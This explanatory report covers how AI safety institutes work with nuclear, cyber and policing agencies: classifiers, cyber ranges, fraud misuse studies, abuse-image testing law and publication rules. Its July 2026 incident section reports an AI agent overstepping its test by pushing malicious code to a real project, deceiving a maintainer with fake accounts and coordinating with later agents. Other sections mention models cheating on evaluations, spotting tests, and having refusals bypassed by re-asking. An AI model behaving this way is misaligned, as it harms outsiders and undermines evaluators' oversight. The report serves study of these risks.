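The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no other frontier model had yet operated in one. The NNSA then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA turned to prevention. On 21 August 2025 they announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations on nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless, according to Axios'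 *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

Anthropic describes how they built it:

1. The NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons and not energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Real conversations would have exposed users' private data.
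4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked its labels. They then repeated the cycle to improve it.

The filter works without secret information because it only has to recognise a type of question, not answer it. The NNSA can tell Anthropic which indicators matter without explaining why. But Anthropic cannot tell whether the NNSA left out an important indicator because it was too revealing to share.

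In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying, whereas nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If Anthropic used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless prompts in the long run, which would mean tens of thousands of false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

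When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic did not give an error rate for real traffic.

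Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, has a background in nuclear safety and regards the project as security theatre. According to the institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good argument against relying on the classifier to protect secrets. But a model could also be dangerous if it collected public material and explained it to someone who could not have understood it alone. The NNSA's red team presumably assessed how well Claude could do this, but the public has not seen its assessment.

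Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It later listed the classifier as a past joint project when describing a wider partnership with the Energy Department on AI for scientific research. Anthropic built the classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories, and its account does not mention the AI safety institute. A large developer may not need the institute as a go-between for nuclear risks, though a small one would probably find it harder to get the NNSA to work with it for a year.

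A similar filter for biology would inconvenience many more people, because medical researchers often have good reasons to ask what an attacker might ask. According to R&D World, Anthropic has worked with the US government on an invitation-only programme that gives American organisations access to Mythos for the life sciences. Anthropic says its newer biology safeguards react 85% less often to harmless elementary questions than the ones it introduced with Fable 5, but R&D World notes that the company has not published how often they still do so.

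### Can outsiders trust secret grading?

Outsiders can't check secret questions or marking, so a poor question could stay in use for years. The graders may also have an interest in the result. A laboratory that wants funding has a reason to find danger, and a government may want to play it down to attract AI investment.

Public proxy tests offer a partial check on secret ones. ABC-Bench and the DualChem questions that Scale AI made with CAISI, for example, measure related skills without the most dangerous details. If a secret test ranked models very differently from a good proxy, the testers would need to explain why. But developers can train on the public questions, and once most models outscore the experts, a proxy no longer helps much in distinguishing more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Also, only people who know the secret details can judge how closely a proxy tracks the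 real risk.

Testers can also publish the design of a test and keep the questions secret. AISI does this when it publishes the number of questions, the number of repeats and the experts' scores. A reader can then check whether the conclusion fits the numbers, though not whether AISI asked the right questions. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards. A government tester could do the same with a secret test by recording in advance what score would count as dangerous.

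A second team with clearance could also grade the same answers without seeing the first team's marks. The two teams could then publish how often they agreed without revealing the questions. They might both miss the same errors, but they would probably catch careless marking. The United States could draw the second team from another of its national laboratories. Britain has fewer places to find a second team, so Dstl might have to exchange graders with an ally, under the usual limits on sharing secrets.

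## What does joint work with cyber agencies involve?

Hacking is easier to test realistically than weapon-making. An institute can build a computer network full of weaknesses and let a model attack it, but it can't ask a volunteer to make a dangerous biological virus. AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its main partner in this work, the NCSC, can turn test results into advice for hospitals and companies. In July 2026, one of AISI's tests went wrong and a model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test.

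### How institutes measure hacking ability

AISI starts with isolated challenges, known as capture-the-flag tasks. In each one, the model has to find a security weakness and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technical person who knows little about security to tasks for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. AISI had 95 of these tasks by the time it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

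These tasks test skills separately, but a real intruder must combine dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with some access to the network and needs 32 steps to take over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment.

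AISI gives a model several attempts at each test and limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can process. The limit affects the score. On the ranges it was 100 million tokens, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, because a model that gets the flag by a route the testers did not intend may lack the skill they wanted to measure. But real attackers also take unintended routes, so testers have to read the record of each attempt before deciding what a success means.

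### AISI's results in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of Cooling Tower and did not finish that range, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

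GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish a range. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could easily be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

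Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly support the sceptics, since Mythos Preview was not unique for long. But this gave cyber agencies little reassurance, because they now had to plan for two such models from two companies.

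The ranges were also easier to attack than well-run real networks, which is a stronger reason for caution. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

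Models have now finished both ranges, so AISI plans harder ones with active monitoring and a simulated response to the attack. The NCSC could help a lot with these, because it knows which defences organisations have and how quickly they notice a break-in. In its research agenda, AISI credits the NCSC, Dstl and LASR with giving it insight into existing threats, but it doesn't say which tests they helped to design.

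Models may soon complete the harder ranges if the length of cyber tasks they can handle keeps growing as fast as it has. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even AISI's February estimate, and it is unclear whether this is the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

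Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and ban users, which is impossible with open-weight models. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before attackers get today's best abilities without those controls.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open weight models are four to seven months behind closed models. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 isolated tasks and, in most cases, ten attempts at The Last Ones. It then matched each open weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates.

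| Open-weight model | Closest match on isolated tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Cost of one range attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | About as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier | $1.19 |

The estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 best. DeepSeek's model was probably more than seven months behind on the long attack, because it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders even then. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The isolated tasks are limited too, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level and a single task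 can change a model's score at that level by up to 12.5 percentage points.

The open models were much cheaper than the two Opus models, which each cost about $85 per attempt on the range. The open models' safeguards were also barely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that kind of projection because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump that open developers might not repeat on schedule. In a joint test that July, AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. CAISI has also compared American and Chinese models since early 2025, on a scale like chess ratings. Both countries' models improved, but the Chinese ones stayed behind throughout, according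 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### From a test result to a warning

Few hospital managers read the test results on AISI's website, but the NCSC already sends advice and alerts to thousands of organisations, and companies are used to acting on them. In April 2026 AISI published its Mythos results with a link to Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme for basic protection, and the two bodies wrote a joint article on how defenders could prepare for frontier AI and use it.

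The advice was mostly familiar: to install security updates, control who can log in, and keep good records of network activity. It followed from AISI's tests, in which the model had beaten badly defended systems. The results gave organisations a reason to take these steps sooner. When AISI published the open-weight estimate in July, it used the estimate to reinforce the NCSC's existing message about basic security and AI-assisted defence.

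The NCSC has published ten questions for organisations to ask before they use an AI model to look for weaknesses. AISI recommends these questions to defenders so that they are ready to deal with whatever the model finds.

The NCSC may also receive AISI research that the public doesn't see. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. This lets the NCSC prepare for a danger that AISI can't safely describe in public, but it also means outsiders can't trace most of the steps between a particular test and a particular piece of advice.

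### The British pilots

The British government also used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. The first pilot was a series of weekly hackathons, where teams from different departments met in person to search government code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, ran the hackathons with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. The government's case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, reports 407 findings from nine organisations in a month. Using the AI cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

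The most serious weaknesses could have let an outsider bypass a login, see private data or run their own commands on a government machine. In one case, anyone could have taken control of part of an important digital service's automated system by posting a specially worded comment on a public code page. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

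The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each piece of code through six AI agents, each challenging the previous one's work, and a person then checked the results. Another ran ordinary scanning software first, then asked a model to work out how several small flaws might combine into an attack. Teams got the best results by giving models narrow tasks within processes like these. The choice of model mattered less, and many of the leading and near-leading models did about equally well. This helps departments on a budget, but it also means that attackers don't need the best model to search the same code.

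The pilot covered only code that the government had already published, so departments could send it to AI companies with little extra checking. This made the pilot quick to run, but it missed weaknesses in unpublished code. A second phase is due to cover unpublished code, with more departments and more models.

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that two pilots had helped to identify and fix "over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities". The word "potential" matters, and the total is hard to interpret for several reasons:

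- The government did not divide it by seriousness or by pilot. If it includes the 407, roughly 600 came from the second pilot, which the government has described only briefly.
- Some of the 407 were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained by other means.
- The case study confirms that departments fixed the critical weaknesses and gave priority to other high-risk ones that attackers could exploit. It doesn't claim that they fixed all 407.
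- The £13,000 paid for tokens, not for staff, although the agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them.

The government also did not publish the number of false alarms or how many of the weaknesses ordinary scanners would have found. The pilot is good evidence that AI can find serious flaws cheaply in real government code, but much weaker evidence of how much safer government systems have become.

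### The American clearinghouse and CISA's missing access

The United States planned a broader arrangement under Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse has to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help decide which ones developers should fix first. It also coordinates the distribution of patches, the updates that repair the flaws.

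The British pilot shows why this could be useful. Nine organisations produced enough findings in a month to strain the people checking them. If dozens of companies used AI models to examine the same widely used program, its maintainers, who are often volunteers, might receive the same report many times, along with many false ones.

The NSA has a conflict of interest in this arrangement because it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed. The government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret, but the order does not mention it. Putting the Treasury in charge may make companies more willing to report flaws. However, the order requires no public reporting, so outsiders may never learn how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled or how long the repairs took.

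CISA's role had been in doubt before the order. In April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported that the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not. The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic over government access.

In its civilian work, CISA is the closest American counterpart to the NCSC. The agencies that could evaluate the model or use it for hacking had a copy, but CISA, which had to warn civilians about it, depended on what those agencies chose to share. Order 14409 later gave CISA a larger role but did not guarantee it access to any model.

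### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found that an AI agent had been trying to insert malicious code into a real software project. AISI had stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that the institute had been using seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. None of the agents broke out of the test environment, because they already had internet access.

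In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 first tried and failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then inferred that its target took software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there without properly checking its link to the target. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real developer, to approve it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called this an "honest mistake", pretended to fix the code and tried to add it again. The maintainer never approved the code.

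AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, where the filters are on. The rate for Mythos 5 is also hard to interpret as a measure of the model's tendencies, because its nine runs were not all independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

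AISI took some of the blame. In some runs, mistakes in its instructions made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had also kept the internet access from earlier tests without reconsidering the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked. The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions.

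The conditions explain how the model could reach real people, but not why it lied to them. Some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI also had an earlier hint that its test environments were less sealed than it wanted. In an experiment it described in April, an agent inside one of them worked out AISI's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures.

### What the October reports concluded

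On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

AISI's researchers recreated the test in a simulation to find out how the model reasoned when it attacked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated people, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

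These results make it hard to excuse the model's behaviour by saying it thought it was only in an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, such a mention could excuse almost anything a model did in a test.

Both organisations found that newer models attacked far less, but they differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. AISI's caution seems right, because GPT-6.2 Astra often suspected later that autumn that AISI was testing it. Not every newer model improved. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

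### Making the tests safer

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. Britain therefore could not run its most demanding tests for most of August and September, even on models it had. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the NCSC helped AISI rebuild its security. AISI now restricts internet access, watches agents while they work and checks more carefully that each task has a permitted solution.

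By August it had also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for incidents it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests that an outside partner had built for it. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A government institute has particular reason to prevent this, because an attack would come from the state's computers and the victim may be in another country.

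Other cyber agencies have begun to advise on the problem. In November the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, for organisations that test models with their safeguards reduced. It warns them not to rely on the model to follow instructions or limit its own behaviour. It advises them to give agents as few permissions as possible, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and practise shutting a test down in an emergency.

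Tighter controls can stop an agent from downloading tools and looking things up. Real attackers can do both, so a test may underestimate what they could do with the same model. AISI is trying to reduce this problem by building controls that allow some connections and block others. The NCSC's knowledge of attackers could help AISI decide which connections a realistic test needs.

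## What do institutes and interior ministries do together about crime?

Fraud, child sexual abuse and ordinary cybercrime happen every day without AI, so a tester learns little by showing that a model could help with them. It matters more whether AI lets offenders work faster, more cheaply or against more victims. To judge that, an AI safety institute relies on what police and interior ministries know about ordinary crime.

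Police records can show which frauds are common, but not how much AI contributed to them. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, an AISI study by Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), reports that British victims of romance fraud lose about £106 million a year. But fraudsters hide what they do, and incident reports rarely identify the AI model they used.

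Organised gangs may gain more from using AI to do their work than from asking it for advice. Romance scammers, for example, already know how to deceive people, but a model could let them write to thousands of victims at once. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance scams, many of which are run by gangs from large compounds full of workers. They also compared how well an AI agent and a human operator built trust with people over seven days of messages. They found that commercial models' safeguards did not detect this kind of automated scam.

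### The criminal misuse team

AISI's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the police and national security agencies to look for the stages of a crime where AI could help an offender most, according to the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*. AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the team in July 2025, five months after the government announced the team, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

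To anticipate future crimes, the team tracks three AI abilities: making realistic audio, images and video; planning combined with web search; and acting without supervision. It also watches for small models that run on a phone, because criminals may adopt them as quickly as other consumers do. AISI's account lists these as developments to watch, without dates or probabilities. The Home Office has separately commissioned reports on how criminals could use AI products in four areas, according to the UK government's *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI*.

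One early test measured whether models would answer criminal requests. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives the example of asking how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. AISI reworded such questions many times, put them to various models, and had another model sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. AISI tells developers which requests the models answered so that they can train their models to refuse them. But each test was a single written question, and a model can give a long answer that is no use to a criminal.

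### What the fraud study found

Mai and colleagues' study used longer conversations to test fourteen models on romance scams, identity theft and CEO fraud, in which a criminal impersonates an executive to get money or information from an employee. AISI lists the study under societal resilience, a different research area, so it may not be the criminal misuse team's work.

They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection and finding more victims, and wrote two questions for each stage. In one version of the questions, the user admitted to a criminal purpose, and in the other gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the marking scheme. An AI model then gave each answer two marks from 1 to 6, one for how ready the answer was to use in a crime and one for how far it went beyond what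 a web search would find.

Of more than 20,000 tests, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for readiness, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning that a criminal could use the material immediately. On the information scale, only 67.5% scored 1 or 2, so nearly a third of the answers organised information better than the experts thought a person could with a search engine.

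An innocent excuse raised the average readiness mark by 0.86 points and the information mark by 1.20. The effect was largest for identity theft, where models refused almost every request if the user admitted to a crime. Standard instructions meant to override a model's safeguards made almost no difference, and neither did the user's apparent technical skill.

Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers were ready to use. One of them helped write a false dating profile while advising the user to be "authentic and honest". *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, says the most harmful answers were "almost entirely concentrated" in open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The study's figures don't support this if "weakened" means retrained.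 The researchers ran many of the models in several configurations. If they tested each configuration equally, the two uncensored models produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers.

The study also has limits that matter for police planning:

- It covered only text, although much of the AI fraud that people report involves fake images or video.
- Nobody did the same tasks with an ordinary search engine, so the comparison with web search rests on expert judgement.
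- The researchers used only simple ways around the safeguards, so a skilled criminal might get more help.
- All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Very few answers scored 5 or 6, which required a tool that could carry out parts of the fraud itself. AISI's later cyber tests suggest that newer models would do better at this.

Mai and colleagues mainly measured how useful a model's information is to a fraudster. A low score suggests that the model would give amateurs little help, but it is little evidence about whether a gang could replace its staff with the model.

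### Why testing for abuse images is illegal

Testers can't simply ask a model for a sexual image of a child, because making one is a crime in Britain, whether the image is artificial or an altered photograph of a real child. Most developers have therefore tested their models by "indirect and imperfect methods", according to the AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

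The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them taken down, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. Each report is a web page that can hold many images, and the total number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number showing the most severe abuse rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) led with the increase in reports.

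Later figures show a clearer increase. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from about 13 in 2024, according to the UK Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

### The testing defence

In November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for people who test AI models for this material. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrower power to authorise such tests. In a letter to a fellow peer, the Home Office minister explained that the new proposal would also cover extreme pornography, advice on grooming children, and intimate images made or shared without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*).

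The defence would work in three steps:

1. Ministers write regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve.
2. The secretary of state authorises particular testers and can attach conditions. Parliament does not vote on these authorisations.
3. An authorised tester who makes an illegal image during a permitted test can use the defence if prosecuted. Ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the regulations can set fines for breaking its conditions.

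The government expects to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The secretary of state could also choose officials in the Home Office or another department, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). AISI could therefore qualify, but it too would need an authorisation.

Hanson told the House of Lords there would be "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards (Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). AISI and the Home Office are to design the safeguards after consulting child protection groups, the police, companies and academics. The safeguards must stop images from leaking, limit what testers may do, and protect the wellbeing of people who may have to look at the results.

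The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). The Act only gives ministers the power to create the defence, so testers can't rely on it until ministers make regulations.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Power to create the defence by regulations | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| List of offences the defence can cover | In force since 29 June 2026 |
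| The defence itself | Needs regulations, and ministers do not appear to have made any |
| New offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create abuse images | Not in force in August 2026 |

The new offence carries up to five years in prison, but police can possess such a tool to investigate crime, and so can members of GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, as part of their work. The Act has no exception for AISI by name. AISI's cyber partner, the NCSC, may therefore be able to examine one of these tools before AISI can.

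Even if the legal defence works, it would not require anyone to test. The children's charity NSPCC supports the defence but wants testing to be compulsory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*. A voluntary system will mostly attract companies that already take the problem seriously. The defence also protects testers only from prosecution in Britain, so a developer that tests its models elsewhere still has to follow local law.

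Testing before release cannot stop offenders from retraining an open-weight model afterwards. The IWF found one web page with links to models adapted to generate images of 128 named victims. AISI and Thorn, a child safety organisation, have therefore published a protocol for the websites that host models as well as for developers. They recommend monitoring and access controls, but acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect abuse images in training data or in a model's output.

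### The United States and Australia

The US Department of Homeland Security investigates online child abuse and financial crime, so it has much of the knowledge that the Home Office brings to AISI. But its documented work with CAISI, through the TRAINS Taskforce, covers weapons, cyber security and infrastructure, not fraud or child abuse.

Australia's Home Affairs department works with police and intelligence agencies on the most serious risks from AI. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the government is also considering restrictions on apps that create fake nude images and ways to prevent AI-generated child abuse material. The government is building AI systems to detect fraud. These plans rely on new laws, regulators and better tools for investigators, and do not include a joint crime team like the one AISI has with the Home Office. This approach may get practical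 help to investigators sooner, but Australia could learn less about which new models are likely to cause trouble.

### Could the research become surveillance?

The Home Office oversees policing, so a method that helps AISI recognise a criminal's conversation with a chatbot could also help the police monitor what people ask chatbots.

The work AISI has described so far gives little cause for alarm. AISI tests models rather than members of the public, and the team says it studies misuse in anonymised data from open sources. In its research agenda, AISI goes further and proposes to analyse criminal prompts with developers and the police, and to study how developers can monitor users for malicious intent. It also wants its findings to help the police decide where to put their resources.

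The fraud study shows why monitoring could harm innocent people. In the study, a fake security trainer asked for the same information as an openly criminal user. A real trainer, a journalist or a novelist might ask similar questions, and a monitoring system would often struggle to tell them apart from a fraudster. Wrongly reporting them to the police could lead to an investigation, which would harm them more than a wrongly blocked answer.

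Another part of the Crime and Policing Act lets border officers make travellers unlock their phones if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying child abuse images. Officers can then scan the phone, but only for images that the police already know about. If a traveller refuses without good reason, officers can seize the phone and download everything on it, which may reveal other offences. In a trial with 44 devices whose owners had agreed to an examination, 70% produced useful intelligence, and only a third of that intelligence concerned child protection. AISI has no stated role in these searches.

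When the UK government launched the criminal misuse team, it described the team's job as research. Neither that announcement nor AISI's accounts of the work set out what the Home Office may do with the findings, or forbid police from using them in investigations. The testing defence has a similar weakness, because a home secretary could authorise the ministry's own officials to run tests. The regulations would have to provide for someone outside the ministry to check those officials' work.

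One way to reduce the risk is to give enforcement to a separate body. Researchers at Lancaster University and The Alan Turing Institute want an AI crime taskforce inside the National Crime Agency, which leads the fight against serious and organised crime in Britain (Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*). They propose it because they think the police are poorly equipped, rather than to protect privacy, but it would also let AISI pass its methods to investigators without handling data about identifiable suspects itself.

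## How do the partners decide what to publish?

When AISI or CAISI finishes a test, it has to agree with its security partner and the model's developer on who may read the results. There are four common reasons to withhold information, and each needs a different remedy.

### Four reasons for withholding a result

A result may depend on classified information. If a Dstl chemist marks a model's answers against classified research, a detailed account of the marking could reveal the research. Only the state can release classified information, so an institute that wants to publish has to ask permission or rewrite the finding to leave that information out. The institute can also show the full version to readers with the right clearance.

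A true finding that contains no state secrets can still be an information hazard, meaning that publishing it could help someone do harm. An example is a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. Testers can leave out the dangerous detail or delay publication until someone has removed the danger. Delay works well for software flaws, which are mostly harmless to disclose once patched, but badly for dangerous facts about viruses, which usually have no equivalent fix.

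Commercial secrets belong to the developer. An institute that tests an unreleased model may learn how its safeguards work or when the company plans to launch it. The company can agree to publication, and some of these secrets lose their value once the model is on sale. An institute can also publish results without naming the model, as AISI did for five models in May 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute*. This protected the companies, but customers couldn't tell which products had done badly.

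The last reason is to protect the test, since developers may train on public questions, deliberately or because their software collects text from the internet. An institute can publish the scores with a few sample questions and release the remaining questions when it retires the test.

An institute should say why it is withholding a result. If it only calls the result "sensitive", readers can't tell whether they might see it next month or never, and officials can use the same label to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. There may also be more than one reason to withhold a report. For example, a report with every state secret removed could still contain a dangerous prompt.

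### The American rules

American policy is to keep university science open by default. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". President Reagan signed the directive in response to fears that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research for military use. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open publication were only a minor source of the leaks.

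If federally funded research of this kind must be controlled for national security, the agency paying for it has to classify it. The agency must consider classification before it awards a grant, and review its grants periodically. It can't leave the work unclassified and then impose a milder restriction because it dislikes the results.

The directive probably protects little of what CAISI does. It covers research that scientists ordinarily publish and excludes work whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. A university study of how to design better AI tests would qualify, but a test of an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer probably would not. The directive also allows restrictions under other laws, such as export controls. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned at the time that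 the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy for fundamental research under its contracts, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

Nuclear information is secret from the start, even if nobody has marked it as classified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data. *Born secret* explains that it covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing the special material they need, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The practice comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, officials gave little thought to the principles behind the practice until they began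 to consider what they could release.

According to *Restricted Data*, the law is usually read to cover even information that no government agency created. A correct detail of weapon design that an AI model worked out from public physics would therefore be Restricted Data under the law as soon as it appeared on the screen. It is unclear how far the government could enforce this against someone who used only public sources. The government has gone to court only once to test its power to block such a publication, in a 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb that ended without a clear answer.

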